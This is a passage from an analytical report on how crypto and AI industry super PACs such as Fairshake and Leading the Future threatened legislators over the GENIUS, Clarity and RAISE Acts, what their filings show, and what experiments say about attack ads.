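Within months, Congress took up the industry's first big bill, the GENIUS Act. It set federal rules for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that their issuers promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Five Democrats on the Banking Committee supported it in March 2025. In early May nine Democratic senators, including four of those five, announced that they could not support the current version, and on 8 May every Senate Democrat voted to block it. This sequence comes from a partisan page by the Senate Republican Leader, but independent reports also describe the reversal. White points out in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* that Gallego voted to block the bill only months after receiving $10 million of crypto support.

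Eleven days later, 16 Democrats voted to advance a revised bill, and it became law in July.

| Vote | Date | Result | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIUS, Senate, first attempt to advance | 8 May 2025 | Blocked | 0 |
| GENIUS, Senate, second attempt to advance | 19 May 2025 | Advanced | 16 |
| GENIUS, Senate passage | 17 June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 |
| GENIUS, House passage | 17 July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 of 212 |
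| Clarity, House passage | 17 July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 of 212 |
| Clarity, Senate Banking Committee | 14 May 2026 | 15–9 | 2 of 11 |
| Clarity, Senate, attempt to advance | 15 September 2026 | 49–50, with 60 needed | 0 |

The House figures come from the official tallies of the House Republican Cloakroom (2025).

Critics of the industry saw the second Senate vote as a surrender to money. Hours before it, Stand With Crypto, a Coinbase-linked advocacy group that rates and endorses politicians, emailed senators' offices to warn that the vote would count toward their scores for friendliness to crypto. Lehmann took the message as a hint that campaign money would depend on the vote. But the money cannot by itself explain both votes, because Fairshake had announced in January that it held $116 million for the midterms. Democrats therefore faced much the same threat on 8 May, when they all voted no,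 as on 19 May, when 16 voted yes.

Other things also changed between the two votes. The Trump family's crypto company had just launched a stablecoin, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, urged senators to vote together so that they could bargain for a better bill. They won new consumer safeguards, limits on stablecoins issued by technology companies, and ethics rules for some temporary government employees, though none for the president. Warren said that the bill's basic flaws remained. Mark Kelly of Arizona said that both parties had negotiated the text and "we got to a place". Democrats who wanted a deal all along could have cast both votes without fearing Fairshake.

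The strongest sign that Democrats feared the crypto industry comes from a private group chat. Jacobin's *Dems Are Being Pushed to Support Crypto for Political Gain* (2025), a republished investigation by The Lever, describes the chat, in which Democratic operatives and crypto advocates worked together to win over Democratic senators. The operatives conceded that Trump's corruption was showing in crypto, but thought it would be "political suicide" for Democrats to reject the industry's wishes. They worried about alienating "a very vocal and wealthy group of donors". They evidently believed that opposing the industry would be politically damaging, which is one of the conditions for deterrence. Still, they were trying to persuade senators, so they had a reason to exaggerate the danger. A party can also worry about losing a donor's gifts without expecting the donor to fund attacks.

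### The Clarity Act

The industry cared more about its second bill, the Clarity Act. The bill, more than 600 pages long, would have split oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, with most of it going to the latter. Supporters argued that crypto needed clear rules that would survive a change of president. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that opponents thought the industry was trying to write lenient rules into law.

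When the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill in May 2026, the only Democrats who voted for it were Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland. Fairshake then had $165 million and had not announced which races it would enter. Brown was running again, for Ohio's other Senate seat, and Republicans were furious that Fairshake would not commit to opposing him, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Fairshake did not give a reason. If it still needed Democratic votes, though, it had a good reason to wait, because money already spent against Democrats can no longer serve as a threat or a reward.

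In July seven mostly centrist Democrats, including Alsobrooks, said they could not vote for the latest draft. They objected to its provisions on ethics, consumer protection and illicit finance but promised to keep negotiating. Trump had made at least $1.4 billion from crypto in the previous year, and the draft left his own Justice Department to enforce the limits on presidential profits. The Intercept's *Trump’s Crypto Corruption Puts Centrist Democrats in Bind* (2026) also reports that Democrats were nervous about facing the industry's money if they went on record against the bill.

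Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Democrats to stop worrying and go on the attack. They could do what the crypto industry wanted and hope that it did not spend against them, he said, adding "good luck with that strategy". Or they could campaign against the industry's attempt to buy influence. He wanted them to treat AI companies' spending the same way. In terms of the earlier condition q × d × V > R, Murphy was arguing that yielding would hardly reduce q, the chance of an attack, and that defiance could win votes and so raise R.

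On 15 September the Clarity Act fell 11 votes short of the 60 it needed to advance. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that four Republicans voted no. Thom Tillis did so only as a procedural step, and the other three cited the bill's possible effects on lending by community banks. Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026), published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, stresses that no Democrat voted to advance the bill "despite regular threats of an Ohio repeat". Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who had voted for the GENIUS Act and was seven weeks from a re-election contest in a closely divided state, did not vote for the bill. Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican also in a close race, voted against it.

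Davis-Diver suggests that senators had noticed that most of the threats were empty. They may also have felt safer because so many of them opposed the bill, like the 40 legislators in the earlier example. Even Fairshake could not afford a campaign as large as the one in Ohio against more than a few of these senators, and most of them would not face voters for years. Trump's profits also gave Democrats a better reason to vote no than they had in 2024. All three explanations could be true, and the last two could hold even if senators believed that Fairshake's ads could hurt them.

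Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026) reported that Fairshake responded within days by committing $30 million to the campaign against Brown. Brown was out of office and had not voted on the bill, so if the network meant the money as punishment, it was punishing the Democrats as a party by making it harder for them to win the Senate.

The CLARITY Act lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have since raised the possibility of a new version, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

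### Brown's return and the 2026 results

Crypto super PACs, including some outside Fairshake's network, spent about $64 million on the 2026 Ohio race. Of this, more than $40 million supported the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposed Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Brown won decisively. Molly White, a researcher who tracks this spending, calls the $64 million the most the industry has ever spent on a single race (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

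The industry spent more against the same candidate in the same state and got the opposite result. This disproves the simple version of Armstrong's claim, that opposing crypto ends a career. It is weaker evidence of how many votes the ads changed, because the political climate could explain either result. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in 2026, and a swing toward the party could have elected Brown even if the ads hurt him. In 2024, Ohio's Republican lean could have defeated him without the ads.

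The Illinois Senate primary in March is harder to explain by the national mood, because all the candidates were Democrats. Crypto PACs spent $10.3 million to defeat Juliana Stratton, who won the primary and then the seat. Stratton was the state's lieutenant governor, and Governor JB Pritzker had endorsed her, so a less established candidate might have lost. But the race shows that $10 million, the sum Fairshake spent against Porter, cannot reliably defeat a strong candidate even in a primary, where attacks should be most effective.

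Some of the industry's closest allies also lost, including Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets and had nearly $2 million of crypto support. The industry's clearest success in November came in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent candidate for Senate. The Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, won and kept his seat on the Banking Committee.

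The network's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, said Fairshake was proud to have helped Ricketts as the biggest spender in the race. He also said that members of the new Congress "will have a choice: protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, had argued just before the results that the industry's position was "night and day" compared with two years earlier. His argument has some merit, because the GENIUS Act is law and an election defeat does not repeal it. Others thought the money had become a burden. Lang and Price report that some progressives won Democratic primaries after attacking their opponents' crypto ties, and they quote Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who saw the results as "souring the political environment for crypto".

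### How Fairshake reached a 92% win rate

Fairshake's main evidence of success in 2026 is that its side won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent, or 92%. It claimed a 91% win rate after 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) disputes what these figures mean. In White's count of 92 races, the network won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

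Safe races can push a win rate as high as a network likes. Fairshake's 10 wins in 18 competitive races amount to 56%. If it adds *s* races that its candidate is certain to win, its win rate becomes

(10 + s) / (18 + s)

The rate is 91% with 74 such races and would be 96% with 162, even though the network would not have changed any more results. Safe races are also cheap to enter, because a candidate who is sure to win will accept a small contribution to the campaign's advertising as readily as a large one.

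White calls this practice "back the winners" and traces it to 2024. Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates that year, 82% of whom had at least a 75% chance of winning. 27 had at least a 90% chance, and 32 were incumbents. White thinks the PACs support such candidates to reward loyalty as well as to improve their own record. Rewarding loyalty makes sense even if the ads don't affect the result, because the winner will vote on crypto bills and may want the same help next time. A network can also withdraw its support. Crypto PACs helped elect Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, in 2024, then spent more than $200,000 against him and for his opponent in 2026. Figures won again, in a district that the state had redrawn to favour Republicans.

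The win rate in competitive races is a fairer measure, but it does not show how much the ads achieved either. Suppose Fairshake's candidates would each have had a 40% chance of winning without its help, and its money raised this to 55%. They would win about ten of 18 races, the same as if they had started with a 55% chance and the money had done nothing. Telling these cases apart requires a good estimate of each candidate's chances before the money arrived, and many more than 18 races.

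Fairshake also did better in primaries than in general elections. It won only one of its four competitive general elections, and its three losing candidates were all Republicans in a Democratic year. That implies it won nine of 14 competitive primaries and runoffs. Crypto super PACs as a whole spent $48.5 million on such contests, and $30.8 million of it backed winners, including Republicans in Alabama and Kentucky and Democrats in Texas, Maryland and Georgia. White concludes that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the industry. This seems right for members in swing seats, but members in safe seats have more to fear from primaries, where the industry still won more often than it lost. The crypto PACs also finished the election with roughly $90 million unspent.

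### Did fear change votes in Congress?

Public Citizen says that the spending in 2024 "frightened many others into pro-crypto positions", and Armstrong's boast assumes the same. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides have an interest in the claim. The industry gains if politicians think it can end their careers, and reformers such as Public Citizen benefit when the public thinks money has captured Congress.

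Sean Casten, a Democratic representative from Illinois, gives a more specific account in an interview with another journalist, which Lehmann quotes. Casten had argued against a crypto measure in the House and found no Democratic colleague who disagreed that it was terrible policy. But many of them said they held vulnerable seats and did not want crypto money helping their opponents, which they found "really scary". If Casten reports them accurately, this is deterrence in the strict sense, because the members still thought the policy was bad but feared the consequences of acting on that view.

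The measure seems to have been a resolution to overturn SEC accounting guidance for banks that hold crypto for customers. It reached the House in May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat and six months before Brown's, so members may have been frightened by Porter's race, which the ads probably did not decide. According to Diehl's advocacy page *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, 21 House Democrats voted for the resolution. Even if fear explained all of those votes, about nine in ten House Democrats did not support it. Casten's colleagues are anonymous, and we do not know how they voted.

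The crypto industry looks for candidates who already agree with it, so the politicians it supports would vote for its bills more often than others even if its money had never changed anyone's mind. Lehmann observes that several of the Democrats who advanced the GENIUS Act, among them Gallego, Alsobrooks and Kirsten Gillibrand, were leading recipients of crypto donations, but this overlap alone doesn't show that the donations influenced them.

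Looking at retiring senators avoids part of this problem, because a super PAC cannot threaten to unseat a senator who is already leaving. When the Senate passed the GENIUS Act, four Democrats had announced that they would not run again in 2026: Dick Durbin, Gary Peters, Jeanne Shaheen and Tina Smith. All four voted no in the roll call that White reproduces. Five of the nine Democrats seeking re-election that year voted yes, as did 13 of the 33 voting Democrats whose seats were up later.

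Deterrence would produce this pattern, in which support was highest among senators facing voters soonest and absent among those retiring. But the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Four members picked at random from the 46 in the Democratic caucus who voted would all be opponents of the bill about one time in eight. Retiring senators also no longer need donations, so the pattern could reflect hope of support as easily as fear of attack. The pattern also did not appear with the Clarity Act, which no Democrat voted to advance, whether or not they were running.

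Lobbying and persuasion could explain much of the Democratic support in 2025. Kara Calvert, Coinbase's vice president of US policy, said the spending put crypto "on the map" and showed members that the industry was real and would last. She was describing attention, which gives lobbyists a chance to persuade members on the merits. Some Democrats wanted basic rules for an industry that had almost none. Others saw that crypto was popular with men and younger voters, who had drifted away from the party in 2024. Mark Warner of Virginia, who voted for the GENIUS Act despite "very real concerns" about Trump's corruption, said the technology was here to stay.

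In May 2025 Ritchie Torres, a pro-crypto Democrat from New York, warned in NOTUS's *Progressives Are Winning the Intra Party Crypto War* that Trump "poisons and polarizes everything he touches" and was doing so to crypto legislation. Between that month and September 2026, the industry's funds grew while its support among Senate Democrats fell from 18 votes to none. The threat of industry spending had worked when crypto was a technical subject with few committed opponents, but it stopped working once crypto became a test of party loyalty.

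Brown is the best documented case of a politician who changed tone after an attack. When he entered the 2026 race, he said that "cryptocurrency is a part of America's economy" and that he wanted it to expand opportunity without putting Ohioans at risk, BeInCrypto reported. By April, the once harsh critic was giving a muted standard answer, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* (2026). Brown had lost his seat after $40 million of hostile spending, so he had an obvious motive to avoid a repeat. But as a candidate in a Republican-leaning state, he might also have dropped the subject because few voters cared about it.

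The industry attacked Brown anyway. It also attacked Osborn, who had spoken positively of crypto, because the incumbent in Nebraska was a more useful ally. Both decisions made sense for a network choosing between two candidates for one seat, but they gave other politicians reason to doubt that a friendlier position on crypto would keep the industry out of their races.

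## What the AI industry threatened and how firmly it was funded

The AI industry borrowed Fairshake's method and drew on its people and donors. Moore noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025) that even Ron Conway, the investor who had cut ties with Fairshake over its spending against Sherrod Brown, returned to help fund the AI group. Public statements, filings and leaked messages help show how much money backed the new threat and how willing the donors were to keep paying.

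### The promise to oppose candidates

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025 and went public later that month. In its launch statement (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI or make AI's benefits harder to spread, "and those who support that agenda". With those last words, it threatened politicians as well as opposing policies. The group named no bill or candidate, so legislators had to guess which positions it would oppose.

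The group announced that donors had already committed more than $100 million and that it would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The legislatures of the first three states passed safety bills for frontier developers in 2025 or 2026. The group has two leaders. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake strategist, is a Democrat who was press secretary to Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Zac Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. They told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that their network would be the "counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*).

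The lead super PAC sends money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, rather than buying election ads itself. In almost identical mission statements, each group says it supports candidates of its own party who have a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and opposes "those who do not". Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, runs ads about legislation. The network later added American Mission Florida, for state races, and Building the Future, which in October 2026 began running ads for supporters of data centres.

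The White House took offence at this two-party arrangement. A person familiar with President Trump's thinking told NBC News that hiring a former Schumer aide to help elect Democrats was "a slap in the face", according to *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. By the spring of 2026, Republicans also had to consider Innovation Council Action, which the White House adviser David Sacks supports. The group planned to score lawmakers on their loyalty to Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to oppose. A Republican could therefore satisfy Leading the Future and still displease the president's allies.

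### The first target

On 17 November 2025 Moffatt and Vlasto named Alex Bores as their first target. They called his RAISE Act "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" in other states, as Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports, so the announcement was a warning to other politicians as well as to Bores. Bores (2026) recalls that the group first pledged "millions" against him and three weeks later specified at least $10 million.

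Accounts of the campaign often say that the network wanted to "make an example" of Bores, a phrase that seems to have come from reporters and opponents. None of the network's own statements quoted in this coverage contains it. The New York Times used it in May 2026 as its reporters' own description. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage in which Bores's campaign put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to the network's founders. The phrase is still a fair summary of an announcement that both named one candidate and warned others.

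Other politicians also needed to know what Bores had done to provoke the attack. An observer told Fortune (2026) that the network sees anyone who leads a push for regulation "without the industry's input" as a target. But TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that he consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and removed a requirement for outside safety audits because the industry would not accept it. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that he then resisted lobbying to weaken the bill further. A legislator in another state could reasonably conclude that consulting the industry was not enough, and that the safe course was to go no further than the industry wanted.

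The network spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, according to *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. That is less than the $10 million it had threatened to spend, but still a very large sum for a House primary.

### What donors promised and what they gave

Leading the Future usually described its funds as money raised or committed, but its filings count only money received. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions to the lead super PAC by the end of 2025. White's tracker also includes later contributions and those made to the affiliates.

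| Donor | Pledge made public | Received | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | No separate figure | $50 million | August 2025 and February 2026, half each time |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | No separate figure | $500,000 | October 2025 |
| A company linked to Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir | No separate figure | $250,000 | By the end of 2025 |
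| Perplexity, an AI search company | No separate figure | $100,000 | August 2025 |

These gifts add up to about $75.9 million. White's tracker lists $80.8 million, but the extra $5 million is in Think Big's receipts and has no named donor. Leading the Future sent Think Big money in instalments of that size, so the tracker may have counted a transfer as a new gift.

Some published totals are off by much more. When a partnership gives money, the committee reports the gift under the firm's name and then lists each partner's share. In a May complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) counted $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in a total of more than $125 million. Based on the filings, the partners' money and the firm's money appear to be the same $50 million, which brings the total down to about $75 million. If the Center used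 the same list for its later estimate that the industry gave more than $180 million, that figure is also $50 million too high.

The network also claimed to have raised more than its super PACs' filings showed. In April 2026, it announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Benzinga reported that $15 million of this came in the first quarter, which implies that the network was claiming $125 million by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the super PACs' filings showed only $50.8 million at that point. The filings showed another $25 million by the end of March.

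This leaves a gap of about $64 million between what the network said it had raised and what its super PACs had reported. The Brockmans' second $25 million, which never arrived, probably accounts for part of it. The other $39 million could be further pledges or gifts to Build American AI, which does not publish its donors. Undisclosed money on that scale is plausible, since Moore reported in September 2026 that a non-profit backed by Andreessen and Brockman said it had $50 million for campaigns supporting data centres.

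Even without the missing money, the network had enough to pose a serious threat. Its lead super PAC had about $51 million at the end of March, enough for five campaigns of the size it had promised against Bores. The full $100 million would have paid for ten. Advertising costs less in most districts than in Manhattan, so the same money could have paid for campaigns against more candidates elsewhere.

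The network received little new money after that. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the lead super PAC had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $20 million to its affiliates. Its balance had fallen by almost exactly the amount it transferred. White's tracker lists no major gift after 11 February 2026.

The network could have afforded more attacks than it made. Its super PACs spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures, about half of what they had received, and still had $34 million in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of the filings.

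### Meta's money for state races

Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up its own super PACs for state elections. It announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which would support candidates of either party for state office, the day after Leading the Future launched. In September 2025 Meta added a national group for state races, the American Technology Excellence Project. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that Meta was prepared to put tens of millions of dollars into each. By March 2026 one Meta-backed PAC had spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the state legislature and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, according to The Texas Tribune.

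State legislators wrote the safety laws that the industry objects to. Their campaigns are usually much smaller than congressional ones, so a million dollars can matter more in a state race than in a U.S. House race. In Texas, Meta also has a direct interest in data centre policy, because it owns data centre campuses there and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for 2027.

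Meta presented its plans as support for friendly candidates. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist who helps run the national group, said that "we need state legislators who will champion our tech future". He did not threaten anyone by name, whereas Moffatt and Vlasto named a target. Although Meta did not say so, a state legislator could still suspect that a company with tens of millions of dollars for its allies might help the legislator's opponent.

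### OpenAI and its president step back

Links to OpenAI made the threat more intimidating, although the company itself had given the super PACs nothing. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, advised on creating the network. In the spring of 2026, employees objected to these links and pressed Lehane about them at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

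On 1 June OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." The company said that it had never given to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. It also criticised astroturfing, or passing off paid advocacy as grassroots opinion. Days later Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Shantanu Jain, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the statement because employees could now show it to congressional staff.

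Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had given Transformer a different account a month earlier. He texted that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked who did what, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. It added that Lehane had offered advice when the founders were setting up the super PAC but had no current role.

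The filings support the denials for the money they cover, because they list the Brockmans and not OpenAI as donors. Leamer may have used the company's name for its president's money. But he also wrote that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, and the lead super PAC's accounts show that it could have given little. By the end of June, it had received about $75 million, sent $43 million to its affiliates and the Florida committee, and kept $31.5 million. At most a million or two could have gone to Build American AI, which had launched a $10 million campaign the previous November. Most of the money for that campaign must have come from other sources, which are not publicly disclosed.

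Greg Brockman withdrew further from funding Leading the Future on about 11 June, when he told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the super PAC had caused and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had promised $50 million from Brockman and his wife, and had said in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March. In May, Brockman had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which some OpenAI employees gave money, attributed his withdrawal to pressure from inside and outside the company. Brockman wrote the message before the New York primary, so the result cannot have caused his decision.

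Politicians learned of the decision only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it. The April filing had shown only that the money was late, so during most of the primaries a cautious candidate had reason to assume that the network would soon receive the $25 million. The withdrawal could weaken the threat in the general election, but it could hardly have done so in the primaries.

*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in October that the AI industry's political spending had failed. Altman is not among the network's main donors, and OpenAI had been trying for months to distance itself from the network, so his remark is better evidence of how OpenAI saw the spending than of what the network would do next. A spokesman for Public First, a rival group, exaggerated when he told The Intercept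 that month that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away". The Brockmans had stopped giving, but Andreessen Horowitz had given twice as much as they had, and much of the money was still unspent.

### A moving line on state laws

The network justifies its spending by saying the country needs a single standard for AI. At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt said they wanted "sensible guardrails", not deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. In November 2025 they began the $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state ones. Leamer claimed "broad public demand" for a national approach, as Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reports. The following April the two leaders said they would judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework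 that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities.

Legislators had reason to doubt that the industry wanted only a national framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. A moratorium removes state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A member of Congress who wrote a strict national bill could not be sure that the network would welcome it, even though it met the demand for a single standard.

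Around the middle of 2026, the network softened its position on state laws. OpenAI moved first, dropping its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsing SB 315, a much stronger bill in the same state. The company suggested that SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could serve as models for federal law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 after it had passed. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, although it had spent millions of dollars against Bores, the law's sponsor.

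The network gave up little by endorsing the two measures, since legislators had already passed both. But the endorsements made its threat less clear. A legislator who wanted to copy the RAISE Act in another state could now point to the network's approval and had less reason to expect an attack than in November 2025, but one who wanted to go further still did not know how much regulation the network would tolerate.

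Andreessen Horowitz did not change its position as OpenAI did. The firm has long argued against state AI laws, and the American Innovators Network, another group it supports, opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. Transformer observes that Leading the Future was trying to please both sides by speaking more favourably about some state laws while still supporting candidates who oppose strict regulation. Its statements had moved towards OpenAI's position, but its spending still matched the position of Andreessen Horowitz, which has supplied about two thirds of its disclosed money.

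The Brockmans' withdrawal reduces this conflict but makes the network more dependent on a single firm. Politicians judging whether the threat will last until 2028 must now mostly guess what Andreessen and Horowitz will do. Both men gave again in 2026, six months after their first gifts, and their firm also supports Fairshake, which is now in its second election. That record suggests they are more patient donors than the Brockmans were.

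### Payments through Delaware companies

Campaign Legal Center's complaint of 5 May 2026 concerns the companies that the super PACs paid. By then Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million, 96.8% of it with Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported spending $4.4 million, about 94% of it with Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the Center found only one other client between them, the network's own Florida committee. Yet the super PACs reported buying a full range of services from them, including television ads, text messages and consulting, and American Mission also listed banking fees.

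The Center argues that companies like these cannot have done all this work and must have passed the money on to established firms. Super PACs have to report whom they pay, and the Center says they cannot avoid this duty by paying a shell company. It argues that Think Big and American Mission should have named the firms that made and placed the ads. By late October the sums had grown to $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny. Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal. The FEC still had too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

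If the allegation is right, the public does not know who made the ads but can still see who paid for them. The hidden payments do not change the donors' totals, and a politician's opponents could still trace an attack to Andreessen Horowitz. In Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Saurav Ghosh offers two guesses about the reason for the arrangement. The firms that made the ads may not have wanted the public to know that they worked against AI regulation, or they may have feared losing clients in one party for helping candidates in the other. If firms did ask for anonymity, the network's unpopularity was already making it harder to hire help.

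### Attack ads against one candidate

The network promised to oppose candidates across the country. Citation Needed records spending in 50 races, but nearly all the money spent opposing candidates went against Bores, and none went against a Republican. The remaining money, about $29.4 million, paid for ads supporting candidates. These ads can also hurt a rival, but they are a less obvious warning to other politicians.

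Other candidates took positions that the network had campaigned against. Colin Allred, a Democrat running for the House in Texas, called for a federal framework that would leave state AI laws in force, and a super PAC allied with Public First supported him, according to The Texas Tribune. The network's totals show that it did not run a substantial campaign of attack ads against him. Not attacking such candidates saves money, but in the reputation models this kind of restraint encourages others to speak out.

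If the network did deter candidates, that could also explain why it attacked so few people. Nathan Calvin, who works for Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Politico that Leading the Future entered the New York race as "a genuinely frightening force", though he thought it left much weaker. Ian Vandewalker, an expert on political money at New York University's Brennan Center, expects that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks instead that the network wanted to "elect kindred spirits", in which case it had little need to frighten anyone.

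The filings show that the network could have paid for more attacks, and its statements make clear that it meant other politicians to take notice. These documents cannot show whether the threat deterred anyone, because they would not record a legislator quietly dropping a bill.

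## Experiments and surveys on whether attack money moves voters

Researchers cannot tell from election results alone whether attack ads reduce a candidate's vote, because groups choose where to spend and the candidates they attack might have lost anyway. Political scientists therefore rely mainly on two kinds of experiment. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves a similar group alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. In a survey experiment, people watch a randomly chosen ad and answer questions straight afterwards.

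### Persuasion in general elections

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They found that mail, phone calls and door-to-door visits in the last two months before a general election changed almost nobody's choice of candidate. From the earlier experiments, they estimated that such contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they could defend was one in 175.

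The researchers attribute this result to party labels, which already tell most voters whom to support, and to news coverage, which has given voters both sides' arguments by the autumn. Replies from opposing campaigns cannot explain the result, because those campaigns do not know which voters the researchers picked and so cannot target them.

Campaigns persuaded people earlier in the year, but the effect faded. In three cases, researchers also repeated the same kind of contact near the election. The figures are approximate percentage points of support, and only those in the first column differ reliably from zero.

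| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| TV ads for Rick Perry, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Door-to-door visits, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The Perry ads lost their effect within a week. An attack that starts many months before the vote may therefore frighten candidates without losing them any votes, unless the group can afford to keep running ads.

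In a few exceptions, campaigns did move voters close to election day. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. This moved about 4% of them. In North Carolina in 2016, flyers attacked the Republican governor over an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters responded well and white voters badly. The group behind the flyers learned this only by running an experiment, and then changed whom it visited.

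In both cases the politician held a position that many voters disliked on a subject they understood, and the group had paid to find those voters. A network attacking a supporter of AI regulation would struggle to meet these conditions with an ad about AI, so it has good reason to attack on another subject, as Fairshake did.

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television, where campaigns spend much of their money. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, filled much of this gap with data on more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. In their stricter test, they compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania, for example, are both largely rural and voted alike in 2012, but one gets its ads from Pittsburgh and the other from Johnstown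 and Altoona. If one candidate buys more airtime in Pittsburgh, the difference between the two counties' votes helps show the effect of the extra ads.

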